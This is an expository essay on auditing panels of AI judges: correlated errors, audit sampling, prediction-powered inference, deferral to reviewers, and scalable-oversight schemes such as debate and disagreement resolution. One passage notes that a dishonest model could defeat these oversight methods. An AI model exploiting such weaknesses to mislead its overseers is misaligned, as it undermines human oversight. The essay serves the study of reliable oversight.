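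To see what this costs, suppose that n judges' errors each have variance v, and any two have correlation r. The variance of their average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of size rv, so it is

(1/n²) · (nv + n(n − 1)rv) = v · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent judges has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 10 and r = 0.21, m is about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation helps less and less, and m cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 4.8 here.

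The most accurate judges' errors were more strongly correlated. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91–93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Frontier judges from different providers shared about as many errors as those from the same provider.

The effective number describes how precisely a panel measures an average. As Hossain and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. For spending reviews, the important quantity is how often all the judges are wrong together. If two judges each have error rate p, that probability is

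p² + r · p(1 − p)

With p = 8% and r = 0.56, both judges are wrong on 4.8% of questions, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. On 10,000 yes-or-no questions, they would agree on a wrong answer about 480 times instead of 64. Comparing their answers would miss about 60% of each judge's errors. Accurate judges still share fewer errors in total than weak ones, because they make fewer errors.

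Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss in a panel of nine judges from seven model families, which was worth about 2.2 independent judges. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. In 29 of those 51 cases, they chose the same wrong label. An expert who reviewed every item on which the panel split would have corrected 251 of the majority's 280 errors, but would have had to read 681 of the 1,000 items.

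Even when there are several possible wrong answers, mistaken models often choose the same one. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% by chance.

Using a second model as the reviewer has the same weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had language models judge the cases where Jev, an inexpensive model that outputs only probabilities, made its most confident errors. The language models repeated the error in 96% of their verdicts, about twice the rate expected if errors were independent. Sending the cases Jev was unsure about to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

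Models can also agree often just because one answer is very common. In Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, language models decided which papers belonged in a literature review. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet the newer models missed 59% of the relevant papers. Most papers are irrelevant, so models that reject nearly everything will usually agree.

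### What a thousand reviews correct

Suppose a committee answers 10,000 questions and an expert who is always right can review some of the answers. The committee's members disagree on 1,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong. They agree on the other 9,000, of which 180 are wrong. The table gives the average number of errors left if the expert reviews the disputed answers first and then agreed ones at random, and if the expert picks from all the answers at random.

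| Reviews | Errors left, disputed first | Errors left, all at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 580 | 580 |
| 500 | 380 | 551 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 522 |
| 2,000 | 160 | 464 |
| 5,500 | 90 | 261 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the first thousand reviews, an expert corrects only 58 errors by choosing answers at random, but 400 by starting with the disputed ones. No disputed answers then remain, and each further correction takes about 50 reviews because only 2% of the agreed answers are wrong. Reviewing only the disputed answers leaves 180 errors and, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, can't reveal how many are left.

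Adding a committee member can reduce the number of shared errors that go undetected, but only if it disagrees with the others more often where their shared answer is wrong. Suppose the committee agrees on 9,000 answers, 180 of which are wrong, and a new model disagrees with 500 of the 9,000. If it disagrees at random, the expert will find about 10 errors in those 500, no more than in a random sample of the same size. If the 500 include half of the 180 errors, the expert will find an error in about every sixth review.

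A weak model is less useful here, even if its errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and open-weight judges, but the open-weight judges were right only about 66% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, an independent judge with that accuracy would dispute about 3,100 of the 9,000 agreed answers, including 119 of the 180 wrong ones. The expert would find errors in 3.8% of the disputed answers, about twice the rate for random agreed answers but far below the 40% for the original disputes.

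### Auditing the agreed answers

To measure the floor, the expert has to review a random sample of the agreed answers. With 300 audits and a true error rate of 2%, the expert finds about six errors. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √(0.02 · 0.98 / 300) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

This formula is rough with so few errors. The exact interval for six errors in 300 runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 70 to 390 errors in the 9,000 answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits.

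Even if none of the 300 audited answers is wrong, the error rate could be above zero. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 audits is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The expert can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to 90 errors.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. Language models had checked the materials for a set of cybersecurity tests in two rounds, and the rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers then examined 90 of these without seeing the models' labels, and the final decisions changed two. Both errors came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the audit had sampled 25, so the estimated error rate for all 1,400 is

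(149/1,400) · (2/25) = 0.85%

or about 12 tasks. The paper warns that this is not an upper limit, because the groups without an observed error may still contain some. If the other 65 reviews had been a simple random sample of the remaining 1,251 tasks, finding no errors would still have allowed up to about 56. The estimate also leaves out any mistakes by the reviewers.

This is stratified sampling. The auditor divides the agreed answers into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each group's error rate by its size. The best sample size for a group is proportional to the group's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,000 agreed answers come from long documents and are wrong 12% of the time, while the other 8,000 are wrong 0.75% of the time. Of 300 audits, about 96 should go to the long documents. Compared with a simple random sample of 300,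 this reduces the margin of error from 1.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and the expert finds about 13 errors instead of six. A simple random sample would need 460 audits to be as precise.

In practice the auditor has to guess the rates. In the covenant study, the presence of a loan document would have been a good guide. The readers found a threshold in 18% of the unanimous negatives that had a loan document, but in only 4% of those that had selected passages and no loan document.

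### Using the models' answers to measure more precisely

Often the goal is an overall figure, such as how many of 10,000 reports state a threshold. If the models' yes answers are simply counted, their shared errors affect the total. In every application tested in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), confidence intervals calculated from uncorrected predictions missed the true value. Using only the expert's labels avoids this problem but discards the useful information in the models' correct answers.

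Prediction-powered inference combines the two. It starts with the average of the models' predictions and adds a correction from a random sample that the expert has labeled:

estimate = average prediction + average of (expert's label − prediction) in the sample

If the models label 24% of reports as having a threshold, and an expert checking a random 500 reports finds 20 missed thresholds and 5 false ones, the correction is 15/500, or 3 percentage points, and the estimate rises to 27%. Because the expert's sample includes reports on which the models agree, the correction also removes, on average, the effect of errors the models share.

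The method needs fewer expert labels when the predictions are accurate, because the corrections then vary less than the labels do. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the predictions by an adjustable weight. The estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from expert labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the number of expert labels an audit needs to detect an effect of a given size.

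Active statistical inference also chooses which items the expert labels. In Zrnic and Candès (2024), *Active Statistical Inference*, each item x has a probability π(x) of review. If it is reviewed, its correction counts 1/π(x) times, as in importance weighting. The estimate is most precise when

π(x) is proportional to √(expected squared error of the prediction for x)

For the 10,000 answers above, the square roots of the error rates are √0.4 = 0.63 for disputed answers and √0.02 = 0.14 for agreed ones, so a disputed answer should be about 4.5 times as likely to be reviewed. The table compares several rules for choosing 500 answers to review, assuming yes-or-no questions whose true answer is yes a quarter of the time. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated number of yes answers.

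| How the expert's 500 items are chosen | Disputed | Agreed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, predictions ignored | 50 | 450 | 189 |
| At random, prediction-powered | 50 | 450 | 105 |
| Active, with the true error rates | 166 | 334 | 82 |
| Active, agreed answers assumed 0.01% wrong | 438 | 62 | 162 |
| Half the previous rule, half random | 244 | 256 | 86 |

The best rule still assigns two-thirds of the reviews to agreed answers. These answers have a low error rate, but there are nine times as many of them as disputed ones, so an expert who wants an accurate total can't ignore them. If the goal were only to correct errors, the expert would use all 500 reviews on disputed answers.

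Trusting the committee too much makes the estimate worse than one from random sampling. In the fourth row, only one agreed answer in 144 is reviewed, so each error found there counts 144 times, and the total varies widely depending on how many are found. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reports this problem on survey data with a model that had poor uncertainty estimates.

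The simplest protection, which Zrnic and Candès recommend, is to mix in some random sampling. This nearly restores the best result in the last row. Li and colleagues choose the mixture using estimates of the model's errors. With enough data and good estimates, their mixture does at least as well as both random sampling and the original rule. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn from data how strongly the review probability should depend on the model's uncertainty.

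### Splitting a budget between correcting and auditing

When the expert can't review every disputed answer, auditing agreed answers leaves more errors uncorrected. Suppose the expert can do 1,000 reviews and uses 700 on disputed answers and 300 on randomly chosen agreed ones. On average 294 errors remain, 114 more than the 180 that remain if all 1,000 reviews go to disputed answers.

A smaller audit at the start is a reasonable compromise. Auditing a hundred answers means making about 38 fewer corrections, but it is enough to distinguish a 2% error rate, which produces about two errors, from a 10% rate, which produces about ten. If the audit finds many errors, the committee's agreement is a poor guide, and the expert should look for their cause before working through the disputes. If it finds few, the expert should review the disputed answers next. Once those run out, further random audits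 don't reduce the number of corrections, because they correct agreed answers as well as any other random choice would.

The review order can be more precise than this. An answer that only one model disputes may be wrong less often than an agreed answer from a group that the audit found unreliable. When the goal is to correct errors, the next review should go where the expected error rate is highest.

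When somebody needs a guarantee, the tolerated error determines the split. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, propose the following procedure for a model that gives an uncertainty score with each label:

1. An expert labels a random sample of items.
2. For each possible cutoff in uncertainty, calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of all items that would be wrong if nobody checked those up to that cutoff.
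3. Find the lowest cutoff at which this limit exceeds the tolerated error. The expert labels every item with that uncertainty or more, and the model's labels stand for the rest.

The share of wrong labels in the finished data is then within the tolerated error with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, but the expert then has to label more items. With a tolerated error of 5%, the procedure spared the expert 60% of the labels for a collection of photographs, but only 14% for the political bias of news articles, where GPT-4o was wrong 38% of the time. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the 14% to 42%.

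The same reasoning applies to the 10,000 answers. If the tolerated error is 3%, or 300 answers, correcting all the disputed answers is enough, since 180 errors remain. But the expert has to show this by auditing the agreed answers. Finding six errors in 300 audits puts the one-sided 95% upper limit at about 3.9% of the agreed answers, or 350 errors, which is too high. Finding twelve in 600 lowers the limit to about 3.2%, or 290 errors, which is within the tolerance. If the tolerated error is 1%, the expert also has to review about 4,000 agreed answers just to bring the expected number of errors down to 100.

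An audit can also be worthwhile because it reveals the cause of errors. When Gun began to count the attached loan documents, all four systems' answers changed from no to yes on 310 reports at once. The readers checked 100 of these reports and found that 98 did state a threshold. To correct the 310 one by one, somebody would first have had to find them among more than 11,000 reports on which all four systems agreed.

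## When the reviewer knows less than the models

The expert who reviewed those 10,000 answers was always right. A reviewer may know less than the models on hard questions, and disputed items are usually among the hardest. Suppose a committee splits on 1,000 items and its majority is right on 60% of them, which leaves 400 errors. Replacing the majority's answers with those of a reviewer who is right on only 55% of the items leaves 450 errors, so the review uses 1,000 labels and adds 50 errors.

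Let p be the majority's accuracy on the disputed items and r the reviewer's accuracy on the same items. Replacing the majority's answers to n items with the reviewer's changes the number of errors by n(p − r) on average, so review reduces errors only if r > p. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) makes this comparison for each item separately, and a model should hand an item over only if the expert is at least as likely to be right about it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which is about passing items from one model to another, also requires the expected reduction in errors to be worth more than the second opinion costs. If an error costs $200 and a review costs $15, the reviewer's accuracy has to exceed the majority's by more than 7.5 percentage points.

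A verdict from a reviewer below break-even can still be useful, as long as it doesn't replace the committee's answer. Suppose the 1,000 items are yes-or-no questions and the reviewer and the majority err independently. They agree on about 510 items, and the majority is right on 65% of those. It is still right on 55% of the other 490, so no answer should change. But any better expert available should start with the 490, because the majority is wrong more often there.

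Testing whether a reviewer is above break-even requires many disputed items with known answers. With accuracies of 55% and 60%, it takes about 750 such items just to reduce the 95% margin of error to the five-point difference between them.

### Fact-checkers who are worse overall but better on disputes

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared how accurately a Google DeepMind fact-checking model and online workers judged the same 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The model searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common verdict was right for 87.7% of the sentences. Several workers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was right for 80.6%. Replacing all the model's verdicts with the workers' would have added about 136 errors.

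On 280 sentences, no more than 62% of the model's verdicts agreed with each other. The model was right on 60.5% of these sentences and the human raters on 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences alone raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 fewer errors for roughly 60 hours of work at the raters' usual pace. This gain is slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff after seeing which cutoffs worked best. About 125 of the model's 236 errors were in the other sentences, which nobody would have reviewed.

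Jain and colleagues then gave the reviewers different kinds of help with the disputed sentences. Seeing the model's reasoning and verdict made reviewers more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain. Seeing one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" made no significant difference. Only the search results with selected quotations helped, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

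In a later round, majority verdicts from people who saw this evidence brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that gain, because many raters had done the task before. In a final round, practiced raters without help reached a combined accuracy of 90.3%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the model's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A break-even test can therefore go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends Mozannar and Sontag's rule to this situation by comparing the model with the expert's current accuracy rather than a fixed one.

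### Two models look for the source of their disagreement

A reviewer who can't answer a question may still be able to check part of an answer. In one multiple-choice puzzle, the task is to identify the intermediate step in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. GPT-4o chose 6, with the calculation 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, with the calculation (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. Checking these calculations takes only arithmetic and counting, though finding the solution takes some ingenuity. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, got the puzzle wrong alone but right after reading the two arguments.

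The puzzle comes from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Jiang and colleagues let the models change their minds instead:

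1. Two strong models answer a question separately and give their reasons. The procedure continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasons, lists the points on which they conflict, and says whose argument is stronger on each. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement.
3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and restates its reasons.
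4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the models agree, up to five times.
5. A weaker judge reads both final positions and gives the final answer. The judge may reject an answer on which the models agree.

The questions came from three expert-level collections: GPQA (graduate questions in biology, physics and chemistry), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 cases in which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three collections and two judges.

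| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge reads two separate arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| First answer of the stronger model | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two answers was always right, so picking one at random would have scored 50%. Always taking the first answer from whichever model was stronger, Claude or Kimi, would have scored higher on average than disagreement resolution, without an exchange or a judge. But this requires knowing which model is stronger on these questions.

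Jiang and colleagues also drew samples in which each model was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution averaged 58.8% accuracy and debate 42.4%, so disagreement resolution moved the models toward the right answer more often than away from it. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, GPT-4o and Claude ended with the right answer only 34–36% of the time, so on the hardest questions the models often settled on the weaker argument.

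### Agreement traps

When both models settle on the wrong answer, Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on,

accuracy ≈ P(both end up right) + q · P(still split)

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining dispute. Agreement traps add nothing to accuracy, and q hardly matters when few disputes remain. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the models came to agree on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted their answer 605 times. The other twelve were the only disputes it had to settle.

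About 230 of the 619 final answers were wrong, and more than 210 of those were agreement traps. More than a third of the answers on which the models came to agree were wrong. The models' stated confidence did little to identify the wrong answers, because it was often high for those too. Before the exchange, the models disagreed on all these questions, so an expert might have reviewed them. Afterwards, an agreement trap is a shared error that looks like any other agreed item. Anyone who lets models resolve their disputes should record where they first disagreed and audit those items separately.

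All the judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person would judge. A person might check the reasoning more carefully than GPT-4o-mini did, or accept the models' agreement just as readily. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges, debate came out about three points ahead, probably because those judges could follow the arguments.

The task also excluded disputes in which both models were wrong, which made it easier than a real review queue, where the right answer may not be on either side. The method also assumes that the models sincerely look for the truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat it, as it could defeat debate.

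### A critic whom the judge has to check

Debate looks better when models aren't required to defend answers they would otherwise reject. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer a question and argue for its answer. A critic, the same strong model in a separate role, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose answers could be checked with tests or an answer key. In the baseline, the judge saw only the answering model's answer and argument.

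They tried five pairs of models. In three, the critic raised the judge's score, an average of F1 for right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, it made no difference. The gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong answers, which is valuable if the verdicts serve as rewards in training. Rebuttals after the first critique added nothing measurable, and the judge's verdicts with and without them matched 94–99% of the time.

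A second break-even rule, this time for the critic, separated the two groups. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one of these judges worked through its own check in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. They point out that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They suggest measuring both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before relying on a critic, which requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

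### People who have already seen an answer

With human reviewers, the results are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions each, alone and then again after talking to a language model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three out of four. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, which is less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answer every time.

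Half of these people also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, though they did better on the questions the model got wrong. This condition most resembles reviewing a disputed item, because the reviewer sees a case for each side.

The second study gave people more time, about 20 minutes of web research per question. Its 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions. They first saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and knew that it was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4. Ten others who did the research without seeing any model's answer also reached 73%.

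The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. A reviewer who finds that several details in an explanation are true may trust its conclusion more, even if another part is wrong. The bias persisted in a second group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

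*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent experiment in which debate helped. The researchers tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In the basic debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy did not improve when a single copy argued for one side.

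This doesn't contradict Recchia and colleagues, because the two experiments used very different single advisers. Carro and colleagues told their adviser which side to argue, so it was wrong half the time, while the adviser in Recchia and colleagues' study gave its own best answer. The baseline should include a model's own best answer, since reviewers can usually ask for it. Carro and colleagues did not test that baseline with people.

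They also found that people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Accuracy was 61.3% across all pooled judgments and 75.0% among people who were at least 85% sure, though only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. A reviewer who is near break-even overall may therefore be well above it on the items they are confident about, so it makes sense to record confidence and let only confident verdicts replace the committee's.

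The same debates had mixed effects on language models acting as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they had to reach a consensus. When two of the three copies started with the correct belief about the topic, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion. So results from model judges are a poor guide to how people will do, and forced agreement can turn right answers into wrong ones in a panel of judges too.

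### When a dispute is easier than the question

There is a good case for sending disputes to weaker reviewers. When two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, so the reviewer has reason to doubt both. The disagreement can also narrow an open question to a single step. In the puzzle above, that step was checking whether a calculation used all four numbers. For a disputed program, it may be checking one input on which the program fails. A person may be able to do either check without being able to solve the original problem.

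The opposing argument is that models tend to disagree where people are unreliable too. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, even specialists often disagreed about the texts that divided the models. Many disputes also have no simple step that a reviewer can check. Two models may recommend different operations because they weigh the same risks differently, and someone without surgical training can only judge which explanation sounds better. The 49.2% result for debate suggests that this kind of judgment may be of little use.

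Each description fits some disputes, so a single accuracy figure for all of them can mislead. A reviewer might be right on 90% of disputes that come down to a calculation and 45% of those that call for specialist judgment, while the committee is right on 60% of both kinds. If the two kinds are equally common, the reviewer is more accurate overall, at 67.5%, but should still handle only the calculation disputes and leave the rest to the committee. Over 1,000 disputes, this split produces 250 errors, compared with 325 if the reviewer handles them all, and requires half as many reviews.

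### Specialists who can only rule options out

For the remaining disputes, a specialist who can't give the full answer may still know that one option is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such answers to measure a model's accuracy. Each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. A specialist picked at random says whether the option in their field is the right answer. A "yes" gives the full answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

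When the specialist says no, the option ruled out is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones. A model that answered wrongly has therefore chosen that option with probability 1/(K − 1). If u is the share of these questions on which the model chose the option that the specialist ruled out, its accuracy A is estimated as

A = 1 − (K − 1) · u

A reviewer who can rule out one wrong option on each four-option question can estimate a model's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. If the model chooses the ruled-out option 10% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it is right on about 70% of questions.

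But each "no" provides much less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of n full answers takes n · (1 + (K − 2)/A) rulings. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options (K = 4) and 70% accuracy (A = 0.7), but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues therefore combine rulings with whatever full answers are available. On medical exam questions, adding 900 rulings to 300 full answers reduced the standard error from about 1.5 to 1.1 percentage points.

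No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the rulings from the benchmarks' answer keys, so every ruling was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and their fields overlap. Many open-ended questions also don't divide into options.

Disagreement between models could show which specialists to ask. Suppose one model diagnoses a heart disease, another a lung disease, and there are ten possible fields. A randomly chosen specialist would have only a 20% chance of covering one of the two diagnoses. A cardiologist and a lung specialist together can check both. If each rejects the diagnosis in their field, both models are wrong, a case that Jiang and colleagues left out of their experiment. However, these rulings can't be used in Yin and colleagues' formula, because it requires specialists chosen at random.
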